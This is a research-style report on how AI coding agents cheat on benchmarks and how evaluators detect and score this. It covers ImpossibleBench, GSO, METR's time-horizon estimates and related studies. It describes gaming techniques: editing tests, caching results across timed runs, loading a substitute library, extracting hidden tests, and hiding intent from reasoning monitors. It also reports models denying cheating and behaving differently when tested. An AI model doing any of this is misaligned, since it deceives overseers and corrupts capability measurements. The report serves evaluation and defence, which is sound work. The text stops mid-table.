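MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, has 25 programs, and its grading blocks several forms of cheating. Agents can run the original program while they work, but the grader moves their code to a separate environment without it, so a submission that secretly calls the original fails. Agents also see some of the tests, so they could write a program that just looks up the expected outputs. Hidden tests, on average 34% of the total, catch this. The grader compares outputs outside the agent's working environment so that the agent can't tamper with the comparison.

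Epoch AI tested these defences by telling agents to cheat to get a high score, and none succeeded against the current version. This is a stronger test than looking for cheating in ordinary attempts, though its value depends on how capable the agents were.

Agents have solved some large MirrorCode tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks to do the same work without AI.

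The models have probably seen many of the original programs in training, so Epoch AI also screened the programs for signs of memorisation. Models rebuilt several programs with no such signs and failed on others that had them, so memorisation alone doesn't explain the results. It may still have helped, because the programs with signs of it could also have been harder, and the models might otherwise have done even worse on them.

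### Sealing the environment or checking afterwards

Sealing has a clear advantage over detection because when agents can't reach the solution, nobody has to decide whether a suspicious attempt copied it, and an honest agent can't be falsely accused. This saves a great deal of review on a benchmark with thousands of attempts.

A sealed benchmark is less realistic because it does not measure how well an agent reads documentation and searches for error messages, as engineers do. FrontierCode 1.1 instead allows legitimate internet use and gives flagged attempts a zero. Its scores therefore depend on a detector that must distinguish reading a library's manual from reading the solution, sometimes on the same website.

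Sealing also blocks only the routes that someone has thought of. The SWE-bench tasks came with leaked history because their makers had not foreseen that agents would search it. Reading the logs is still useful in a sealed environment because it can reveal a route that was overlooked. Gui cites a Cursor report that most of one frontier model's successful attempts had recovered the fix, and that sealing the history and the web substantially lowered the model's score.

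The two methods interact, because a detector becomes less trustworthy as cheating becomes rarer. Suppose it catches 80% of copied attempts and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones:

| Copied attempts out of 1,000 | Copies flagged | Honest attempts flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 33% |
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 86% |

If sealing reduces copying from the first level to the second, the same detector's flags go from mostly right to mostly wrong. This may have happened with MLE-bench's log check, whose flags all turned out to be false. In a well-sealed benchmark, a flag should therefore lead to human review, not an automatic zero.

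GLM-5.3 Flash tried to download the answer, failed, and then worked out a fix itself. A correct fix would show that the model can solve the task, so it should count toward a score for ability. The evaluator should still report the attempted download separately, because a developer deciding how much access to give the model would want to know about it.

### Whether recall counts as copying

Gui and MLE-bench treat looked-up solutions the same way but differ on remembered ones. Gui counts a fix reproduced from memory as honest work because the model already had that knowledge when the attempt began, while MLE-bench forbids agents to write remembered answers into their predictions.

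Recall is arguably not cheating, because the agent has not used a forbidden source and may be unable to tell a remembered solution from one it has worked out. Human engineers also reuse code they remember, and nobody objects when they recall a standard algorithm.

Recall does matter, however, if the score is meant to predict how the agent will do on new or private code. An agent that remembers the fix to a Django bug gains a point, but that point is weak evidence that it can fix bugs in a company's internal software. Recall then inflates the score as much as downloading the fix would.

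How much a model's memory inflates its score depends on what it remembers. Knowing how Django validates usernames is ordinary expertise that would help with many tasks. Knowing from the release notes that Django 4.1 added `edit_only` is more specific, but a well-informed engineer could know it too. Reproducing the full patch with its line numbers helps with only one task. Vetto adds that a model that has read a program's source code may be unable to recall it when shown only the program's behaviour, so exposure alone does not establish an advantage.

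The most sensible policy is to treat recall as contamination, which is a fault in the choice of tasks, and not to change the individual attempt's grade. A zero for suspected recall would penalize models for having learned popular software well, and no log could establish whether a model had recalled the solution. Benchmark makers can address contamination by writing new tasks or keeping some private, as MirrorCode does with 3 of its 25 programs. A model that does much better on the public programs than on equally difficult private ones has probably relied partly on recall.

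## ImpossibleBench: testing whether cheating is detected

For three of the models tested on ProgramBench, LLM judges disagreed on roughly half of the tasks about whether the model had cheated, and nobody knew how often the majority was wrong. People can count false alarms by reading the flagged attempts, as they did for MLE-bench, but this doesn't show how many cheats the detector missed. Measuring a detector's accuracy requires attempts already known to be cheating or honest.

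In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) produced attempts at cheating by altering tests to contradict the task's written specification. They told agents that the specification takes priority. An agent that follows the specification fails the tests, so an agent that passes must have violated it.

### Making the tests contradict the task

The researchers started from two benchmarks: LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems that each need only one function, and SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks involve whole repositories. They had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests in two ways. For the online shop, where an order of exactly 50 euros should ship free, the results might be:

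```python
# One-off version: the expected fee is wrong
assert shipping_fee(50) == 5

# Conflicting version: the same order must cost both amounts
assert shipping_fee(50) == 0
assert shipping_fee(50) == 5
```

For the SWE-bench tasks, ImpossibleBench ran the altered tests on the reference solution and on the unchanged code, and kept a task only if both failed. This left 349 tasks, each in both versions. It skipped this check for the 103 LiveCodeBench tasks because they have no reference solutions.

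Unlike in SWE-bench, agents could read and edit the tests. They could also submit up to 10 times, with feedback on failures. Their instructions were not to modify the tests, and to stop if they found a flawed one.

The claim that every pass is a violation is nearly true, but one of the paper's examples allows an exception. In it, an error message has to match both the name of a missing attribute and the name of the property that used it. A message that mentions both would pass, and many developers would find it helpful. A pass also doesn't prove that the agent meant to cheat, since the agent may have misunderstood the task.

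### How instructions and test access changed the cheating rate

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. The table gives rates for the conflicting SWE-bench tasks:

| Condition | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
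|---|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 54% | 49% | 50% |
| Looser instructions | 66% | – | 55% |
| Agent can stop and ask for a human | 9% | 12% | Much smaller effect |

The wording of the instructions mattered more on the LiveCodeBench tasks. When the instructions only told agents to implement the specification and leave the tests alone, GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of the conflicting versions. Telling them to stop and report flawed tests instead of coding around them lowered the rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. The wording did not significantly change scores on the original problems.

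Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but agents then did worse on the original SWE-bench tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them and preserved honest performance. That helped most with models like Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. GPT-5 and o3 also cheated in ways that read-only tests don't prevent, such as writing code that recognises the test inputs.

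Averaged over all the models, giving agents feedback and more submissions raised the pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised the cheating rate on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%. A model's cheating rate therefore depends on the conditions it is measured under, and means little unless those conditions are known.

### How many cheats the judges caught

Zhong and colleagues gave logs of passing attempts to two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The judges caught 86–89% of the cheats on the LiveCodeBench tasks. On the SWE-bench tasks, Sonnet 4 caught only 42–50% and Opus 4 caught 57–65%.

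One missed cheat came from a Django task about replacing two outdated names for database settings. The altered test required the outdated name to override the new one when a user supplied both. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and called it backward compatibility. The Opus 4 judge accepted the explanation, even though its prompt listed backward compatibility as a possible excuse and instructed it to answer "cheating" when unsure.

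The experiment is much less informative about false alarms. The researchers also ran the judges on passing attempts at the original tasks, but did not know which of those attempts involved cheating. They read some of the flagged attempts and found that most were real cheating, so the share of attempts flagged is only an upper limit on the false alarm rate.

Other studies also detected cheating well on small tasks. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared LLM judges, extra hidden tests and a check for edited test files on LiveCodeBench problems, with human review as the standard. The LLM judges were highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added little.

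In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used a program to flag cheating on ImpossibleBench's LiveCodeBench problems. At first 78% of the program's flags were correct, and after a revision at least 99.4% were. But language models confirmed the flags, and the program only had to detect exploitation of one known faulty test, which is easier than detecting cheating on repository tasks.

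### When half of the flags are wrong

The rarity of cheating, which makes a detector's flags less reliable, also determines whether automatic penalties improve the grades. Suppose 5% of 1,000 passing attempts cheated, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cheated (50) | 45 | 5 |
| Honest (950) | 47.5 | 902.5 |

Only 45 of the 92.5 flags are right, or about 49%. If *p* is the share of passing attempts that cheated, *d* the share of cheats that the detector catches and *f* the share of honest attempts that it flags, then:

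share of flags that are right = *pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If the honest passes are all correct, only the 50 cheating attempts get the wrong grade without a detector. If every flagged attempt automatically scores zero, 5 cheating attempts still pass and 47.5 honest attempts fail, so 52.5 grades are wrong, slightly more than without the detector. Automatic zeros reduce the number of wrong grades only when more than half of the flagged attempts are cheating.

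Automatic zeros don't make the overall score much more accurate either. If the 1,000 passes came from 2,000 attempts, the reported pass rate is 50% and the true rate, excluding cheating, is 47.5%. Automatic zeros lower the reported rate to 45.4%, which is too low by almost as much as 50% was too high.

A developer might reasonably accept many wrong penalties during training, because rewarding cheating does more harm there than random false alarms. But penalties can also train models to hide their cheating. Vaid cites an experiment in which models kept cheating after a monitor of their reasoning was added to the reward, and wrote reasoning that hid their intent.

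For a published score, a person should confirm each flag before it changes a grade. In the example, that means reading about 93 logs instead of 1,000. When the US standards agency NIST searched old evaluation logs for cheating, it had people validate every successful cheat it reported. It found it useful to start with LLM reviewers that flagged too many cases, since people could remove false alarms later but could not recover cases that had never been flagged. NIST warned that its tool could still have missed some cheating.

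The reviewer has to read the code as well as the agent's account of it. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, skimmed attempts by Claude Fable 5.2 that a grader had marked as cheating and at first thought the grader was wrong, because the model's explanations sounded honest. peralice then looked more closely and found that the code used materially different numbers from the ones the model had reported.

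Having people confirm the flagged attempts does not find the cheats that were missed. In the example, only 5 of the 907.5 unflagged attempts cheated, so a random sample of 100 would more often than not contain none. Measuring misses takes less work on tasks with known labels.

If *d* and *f* are known, an evaluator can also estimate the true cheating rate without reviewing every flag:

*p* = (share of attempts flagged − *f*) ÷ (*d* − *f*)

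Here that gives (0.0925 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85 = 0.05, as it should. But the estimate depends heavily on the detector's error rates. With the same number of flags, it would be 7.7% if the detector caught only 60% of cheats, and 2.7% if it flagged 7% of honest attempts. The correction also applies only to the average, not to individual grades.

Published cheating rates vary widely. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) lists two earlier audits of cybersecurity tasks, which found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful ones. Its own audit of 22 models found cheating in 37.1% of passes under ordinary instructions. If all three rates were shares of passing attempts, 5%, 39% and 91% of the example detector's flags would be correct, respectively.

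### Cheating rates of current models

The models in ImpossibleBench date from 2025, and some of their successors cheat much less. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheated in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. The table combines its figures with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results:

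| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates are not comparable with ImpossibleBench's, partly because Gray Swan counts more kinds of behaviour. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a file that another team was still using. That is harmful, but it is closer to carelessness with other people's property than to cheating on a test.

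The table also shows why raw flag rates should not be published as cheating rates. If 0.8% of one model's passing attempts and 4.1% of another's involved cheating, the example's detector would flag 5.7% of the first model's passing attempts and 8.5% of the second's. The second model's cheating rate would be about five times the first's, but its flag rate would be only 1.5 times as high. Only about one in eight of the first model's flagged attempts would involve cheating.

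Low cheating rates may partly reflect models recognising a test. peralice gave Claude models a honeypot, a task with a planted shortcut, and Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. On a larger set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although Gray Swan found identical rates for the two. peralice calls these results very tentative, but they are a reason to doubt that one benchmark's rate will hold elsewhere.

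Telling agents not to cheat can reduce cheating but doesn't eliminate it. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest wording cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but instructions against cheating increased it in four models. Asking an agent afterwards whether it cheated is also unreliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it.

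### What agents do after seeing an accepted cheat

These studies mostly treat each attempt as independent, but agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's code. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them instances of GPT-5.6 Luna, to find out whether cheating spreads. Each agent got an ImpossibleBench problem with one faulty test and an explicit rule against cheating. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' submissions. An automatic check labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one.

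Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even without an example to copy, a single agent cheated in 30 of 68 cases when it read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

Catching cheats did not fully stop them from spreading, as other agents could still learn from a rejected cheat how to get past the test. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats in the record cheated too. In another, a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%.

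Early warnings worked better than late ones. After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one labelled as accepted.

Evidence is mixed on whether cheating carries over to new problems. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

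Results also differed by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found the opposite ordering, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but agents have also copied cheats that nobody planted. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs on a platform that added every accepted proof to a shared library. Agents that looked there for good technique found fraudulent proofs and copied the method.

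One false accept can therefore lead to many more if later agents see the verdict. Evaluators can prevent this by giving each attempt a fresh workspace. Teams that need a shared record could follow Vaid's suggestion and label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

### From impossible tasks to ordinary ones

An agent can pass an impossible task only by cheating, so the cheating rate on these tasks can't be used as *p* in the base-rate formula. Suppose an agent honestly solves 80 of 100 ordinary tasks and cheats on 54% of the other 20, which is GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks. About 11 of its 91 passes would then be cheats, or 12%. Even 12% is probably too high, because Zhong and colleagues found that agents cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks, and the 20 unsolved tasks would tend to be harder.

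Studies of solvable tasks do find lower rates of cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave 13 models tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and the models took these shortcuts in 0% to 13.9% of cases.

It is less clear how well the judges' detection rates carry over to ordinary tasks. Cheating code on an impossible task contradicts the specification, so a careful judge can find the contradiction by comparing the two. A cheat is harder to see on an ordinary task when it gives the right answer for every tested input and fails only on others. ImpossibleBench also doesn't test whether a judge can detect copying from leaked answers.

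*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) is closer to ordinary work. It plants shortcuts in Terminal-Bench tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. The labels are reliable for the planted shortcuts but don't cover others that an agent may find.

Agents also cheat outside benchmarks. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents. A language model labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering. Nobody knows how many tasks went well, so these counts don't give a rate.

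In everyday work, it may also be unclear whether an agent is wrong to follow a test that contradicts the description. The test may be newer, and a developer might want the agent to satisfy it and mention the conflict. ImpossibleBench avoids this ambiguity by telling agents which one takes priority, but a judge of ordinary attempts often has to decide which one should.

An evaluator who wants a detection rate for a particular benchmark could mix altered tasks with the ordinary ones, using the same harness and instructions for both. The altered tasks should be hard to recognise, since models like Fable 5.2 may behave differently when they know they are being tested.

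## GSO and METR's time horizons: scores with cheating removed

An evaluator who finds cheating must decide how to score it. GSO, a benchmark in which agents speed up software, publishes scores with and without the successes flagged as cheating. METR has estimated one model's time horizon by treating cheating in three ways, and the estimates range from 11 hours to more than 270 hours.

### How GSO grades a speedup

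*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) collects 102 tasks from the histories of 10 codebases, each based on a developer's change that made the software faster. The agent gets the code from before that change and a script showing a typical use. It has to make the script run faster without changing what the software does. The paper reports that about 60% of the tasks need edits outside Python, often in C.

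Hidden tests then check correctness and measure running time on a range of workloads. The speedup is the old running time divided by the new one. An attempt succeeds if it passes the correctness tests and reaches at least 95% of the developer's speedup. Suppose the online shop's yearly sales report took 10 seconds and a developer cut that to 4, a speedup of 2.5. The agent needs a speedup of at least 0.95 × 2.5 = 2.375, so its version must finish within about 4.2 seconds. A correct patch that takes 5 seconds fails, even though it halves the running time. The benchmark's main score, Opt@1, is the share of tasks on which a single attempt succeeds.

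Running times also depend on the machine. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, reran GSO's reference solutions three times on each of four types of cloud machine. The reference solution beat the original code every time in 91 of the 102 tasks, but it always met GSO's condition for including a task in only 39. That condition is usually a speedup of at least 1.2 on every selected test. An honest attempt near the threshold could therefore pass on one machine and fail on another.

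### Fast only on the benchmark

Benchmarks usually run a program several times and average the timings to reduce noise, which makes it easy to cheat. If the grader runs the sales report 20 times, an agent can store the result of the first run and return it for the other 19. The measured average falls from 10 seconds to 0.5, a 20-fold speedup, but a shop owner who runs the report once still waits 10 seconds.

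Storing results is also a normal way to make software faster, and it's the right solution if the shop displays the same report all day. Whether it counts as cheating depends on how people use the software and what the agent was told. GSO's prompt, reproduced on Epoch AI's *GSO* page, includes instructions to make general improvements and not to overoptimize for the inputs in the script.

*PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on SWE-fficiency-Lite, a similar benchmark with 100 tasks. One agent received its patch's running time after each submission and could keep improving the patch. It matched the human expert on 62 tasks, but a detector flagged 18 of those patches, and 14 of the 18 stored results or kept other data between runs. The researchers then changed the script to time only the first run. When they ran the agent again, it matched the expert on 49 tasks,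 and the detector flagged only 3 of those patches. Fixing the measurement thus prevented most of the cheating that the detector would otherwise have flagged.

*Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them* (Shetty and Jain, 2025) describes cheating on GSO. OpenAI's o3 had to speed up NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. The model added a file that Python runs automatically at startup. This file made the tests load a different copy of NumPy containing o3's own fast function, so they never measured the code that o3 was supposed to improve.

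Two of the other cases look more like ordinary bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a quick test for whether a list of row numbers was an unbroken sequence, but it checked only the first, middle and last numbers. The list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4 passes that test, so the software returns rows 0 to 4, including row 3, which isn't in the list. A Gemini model sped up the data-checking library Pydantic by deleting code that users need to save some objects to a file. More thorough correctness tests would reject both patches without anyone having to decide whether the agent cheated.

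GPT-5's patch for NumPy's exponential function is harder to classify. For half-precision numbers, a compact format with only 65,536 possible values, the patch looks up the answer in a table. It passes other cases to the original function. Lookup tables are a respectable technique, but this patch speeds up only a case that some tests use, and it drops other normal behaviour of the function. Shetty and Jain call it cheating, though they acknowledge that the boundary can be surprisingly ambiguous.

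### How the detector votes

GSO's cheating detector examines patches that have passed the tests. For each one, a program combines the patch with the relevant tests, the reference solution and a short rubric for telling real improvements from cheating. GPT-5 evaluates this material several times independently, giving a verdict and reasons each time. The detector adopts the majority verdict and reports the majority's share of the votes as its confidence, so four votes out of five for cheating give a confidence of 0.8.

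As with ProgramBench's nine judges, voting corrects random mistakes but not shared ones. All the votes come from the same model reading the same material, so a confidence of 1 means only that GPT-5 gave the same answer every time.

Shetty and Jain tuned the detector by reviewing hundreds of its flags by hand. Deng, Liu and colleagues added SWE-fficiency's detector, which looks for patches that check which program is calling them. Such a patch can run fast code for a timing script and correct code for a correctness test.

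### Raw and adjusted scores

GSO's leaderboard has a "hack-adjusted" column, which penalizes models for successes flagged as cheating. In November 2025, Shetty and Jain reported that models cheated in an average of 30% of their attempts. In 18% of attempts, the model cheated and passed the correctness tests. Only 1–5% of attempts involved cheating, passed the tests and reached the required speed, because crude tricks rarely match an expert's speedup on varied workloads.

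When scores are low, a difference of a few points can change a model's rank considerably. The adjustment moved o3 from second place to sixth and Kimi K2 from fifth to tenth. Deng, Liu and colleagues used the combined detector to publish scores with and without the adjustment for several agents. Their harness, PerfAgent, shows the model where the program spends its time and asks it to keep improving its patch.

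| Model and harness | Raw GSO score | Adjusted score | Successes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, OpenHands | 20.6% | 19.6% | 1 of 21 |
| GPT-5.1, Codex | 18.6% | 17.7% | 1 of 19 |
| GPT-5.1, PerfAgent | 44.1% | 39.2% | 5 of 45 |
| Kimi K2, OpenHands | 9.8% | 3.9% | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K2, PerfAgent | 10.8% | 5.9% | 5 of 11 |

Removing cheating eliminates about half of Kimi K2's successes, so its raw score is a poor measure of its ability to optimize code. GPT-5.1 loses one task in either OpenHands or Codex, which is probably less than the effect of changing the machine.

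Scores have risen quickly since GSO launched in 2025, when no model reached 5%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO*, a copy of the results stored in July 2026, lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 44.1% and GPT-5.5 at 40.2%. It does not show whether these scores were adjusted for cheating, so they are best treated as unadjusted.

### From success rates to hours

METR's estimates are much more sensitive to how it treats cheating, because it derives a time horizon from a fitted curve instead of counting the share of tasks solved. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR uses more than 100 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it pays skilled people to do the work and takes the average time of their successful attempts as the task's length. Each model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve that relates the model's chance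 of success to task length, and the time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

LLMs, keyword searches and METR's staff flag runs that may involve cheating. Several people review the flagged runs and decide how to score them. By default, cheating counts as failure.

A curve of this type can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the task's length, *h* is the time horizon and *b* controls how steeply success falls on longer tasks. Suppose a model honestly solves 80% of 4-hour tasks and 40% of 16-hour tasks. The curve through these two points gives a horizon of about 12 hours. Now suppose it also cheated its way through another 30% of the 16-hour tasks. Counting these as successes raises its rate there to 70%, and the horizon jumps to about 141 hours. The success rate no longer falls below 50% on any task in the set, so the estimate depends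 on extending a nearly flat curve far beyond the longest task.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It appears to be the latest model with published time horizon estimates that count cheating as failure and, separately, as success. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

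| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It had warned in May that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so the highest figure is not evidence that the model can do seven weeks of human work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the lowest figure would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6.

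METR instead relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend. It judged from these that the model's software and research skills were not significantly beyond the state of the art, and that the model did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

The gap was smaller for an earlier model, GPT-5.4. An AI-generated news report by Smith gives METR's estimates as 5.7 hours when cheating counts as failure and 13 hours when it counts as success. A few more successes on the longest tasks can raise the estimate substantially, so the much larger gap for GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't mean that it cheated ten times as often.

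### A pass rate of 41.5% and a solve rate of 26.1%

The size of the problem is easier to see in an ordinary pass rate. In Kouremetis's audit for the security company Dreadnode, 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity challenges under three prompts, producing 1,518 logs. An LLM judge classified every tool use, and a program searched for signs of cheating the judge had missed, such as a web search that named the competition a challenge came from. The judge then reconsidered the cases where it and the program disagreed, and a person resolved any that remained.

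With the baseline prompt, the models passed 41.5% of their attempts on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some models' pass rates were up to five times their pass rates without cheating.

However, the baseline prompt did not restrict the use of tools, which included web search. A model that looked up a published solution therefore hadn't disobeyed an instruction, but it also hadn't shown that it could find the security flaw. The models solved the challenge themselves in 26.1% of attempts, and they might have solved more if they had been unable to look up the answer.

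Kouremetis also counted cheating that didn't work. The model cheated and passed in 15.4% of attempts and cheated and failed in another 17.6%, so it cheated in 33.0% overall.

### Flagged attempts and untrustworthy scores

Those failed attempts are rightly flagged for cheating, but their scores of zero need no correction. Honest attempts sometimes get wrong scores because the grader is faulty. An evaluator therefore has to check separately whether the agent cheated and whether the score is reliable.

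In *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), agents fix bugs over several turns of conversation with a simulated user. The benchmark similarly separates rules for the agent from rules for the grading system. The agent cannot access material that would give away the solution. For grading, tests run after every turn, and an LLM judge writes a verdict, which a reviewer model from a different family can rewrite before it takes effect. If a test rejects working code because of its interface, the system can adapt the test and run it again. The benchmark also fixes in advance what the simulated user may reveal, because a user that improvised freely could make the same task easier for one agent than for another.

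Reviewing logs for cheating would miss most faults of this second kind. In GSO, for example, a task whose reference solution is fast only on some machines can produce unreliable scores even for agents that did not cheat. Removing flagged attempts would not fix those scores.

### Four ways to treat a flagged attempt

Evaluators can count attempts with confirmed cheating as failures, exclude them, rerun them, or report the score both with and without them. The best choice depends on what the agent could have done without cheating, which may not be clear from the log.

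Suppose models A and B each pass 60 of 100 tasks, 20 of them by cheating. Model A could not have solved any of its 20 honestly, so its true ability is 40%, while model B could have solved all of its 20, so its true ability is 60%.

| Treatment | Model A (true ability 40%) | Model B (true ability 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the score unchanged | 60% | 60% |
| Count as failure | 40% | 40% |
| Exclude | 50% | 50% |
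| Re-run without the shortcut | 40% | 60% |
| Report both scores | 40% and 60% | 40% and 60% |

Counting cheating as failure gives the right score for model A but underrates model B by 20 points. It is also a good rule for training because it removes any benefit from cheating. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes giving zero reward to submissions that pass the tests but that a judge model classifies as cheating.

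Excluding the cheating attempts gives both models a score of 50% (40 of the remaining 80), which is wrong for both. Excluding them would be fair only if they were typical of the rest. In METR's evaluation they were not, and discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that best measure a strong model's ability.

The result also depends on which attempts the evaluator excludes. In Dreadnode's audit, excluding only successful cheating attempts would give an average score of 30.9%, while excluding all cheating attempts would give 39.0%. The second rule rewards unsuccessful cheating, because it removes those failed attempts from the total.

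Excluding tasks can also change a score when nobody has cheated. Chen and colleagues list GPT-5.2 at 27.5% on GSO, while Stanford's copy has 32.2%. The first figure matches 28 successes out of 102 tasks and the second matches 28 out of 87, so the higher score probably leaves out 15 tasks with no recorded result.

Re-running is the only treatment that distinguishes the two models, but the evaluator must first close the shortcut. The evaluator must also re-run every attempt at the affected task, because re-running only the flagged ones gives the agent a second chance. For example, if an agent solves a task honestly half the time and cheats whenever its honest approach fails, re-running only its flagged attempts will turn half of them into successes and raise its score from 50% to 75%.

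The SWE-fficiency-Lite experiment is a real example. With cheating counted as failure, the agent originally scored 44%. When the researchers repaired the timing and repeated all the tasks, its adjusted score was 46%. If it could have matched the expert on all 18 flagged tasks, its score should have risen to about 62%. This agent was evidently much closer to model A than to model B, although the tasks were repeated only once, so chance may have affected the result.

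Reporting both scores takes little extra work and lets readers choose between them. The range between the scores contains the true ability if the detector has found all the cheating and flagged nothing else, but it may be too wide to be useful, as it was for GPT-5.6 Sol. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts a mark beside each score to show whether an auditing agent found cheating. The auditor agreed with a human on all eight test cases, but only one of the eight was free of cheating, so the test provides almost no evidence about false alarms.

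A sensible default for a public ranking is to count confirmed cheating as failure and show the raw score beside the adjusted one. Decisions about safeguards need more caution, because the adjusted score understates the capability of a model that resembles B. When the two scores lead to different decisions, it is worth paying for a re-run.

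## How the schemes combine signals into a score

Published schemes follow four basic rules for scoring: use tests alone, take a weighted average of the signals, apply gates and then compute a weighted score, or have a judge weigh all the evidence. Counting confirmed cheating as failure is an example of a gate, because it lets one signal overrule all the others.

SWE-bench uses tests alone. Other schemes take a weighted average of several signals, so strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. *Taming Scylla* (Villmow, 2026) describes Scylla, a framework that takes this approach to compare setups of Claude Code. Three Claude models judge each attempt on functional correctness (weight 0.35), code quality (0.20), overall quality (0.20), proportionality (0.15), and the build (0.10). Proportionality means that the change is no larger than the task needs. Scylla averages the three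 judges' scores and passes an attempt if the result is at least 0.60.

The formula has no gating criteria. A tidy patch for the online shop that left the shipping bug in place could therefore lose all 0.35 points for correctness and still pass with 0.65. A sensible judge would probably deduct points in other categories too, but the formula doesn't require it.

FrontierCode applies gates before its weighted score. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, add a milder penalty in their benchmark of 100 tasks, which engineers wrote for codebases they know well. Some of its criteria limit the score instead of zeroing it. The paper calls them blockers, which is FrontierCode's word for gating criteria, so "capping criteria" is a clearer name. The score of an attempt is:

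- 0, if it fails any gate, such as leaving the project's own tests unchanged
- at most a fixed cap, for example 0.60, if it fails a capping criterion
- otherwise, the weighted sum of its criterion scores

The sudo L7 judge weighs all the evidence for each criterion, but it has no discretion over how the verdicts combine.

| Scheme | Signals, in order of use | What can zero an attempt | What earns partial credit |
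|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro | Hidden tests | Any failed test | Nothing |
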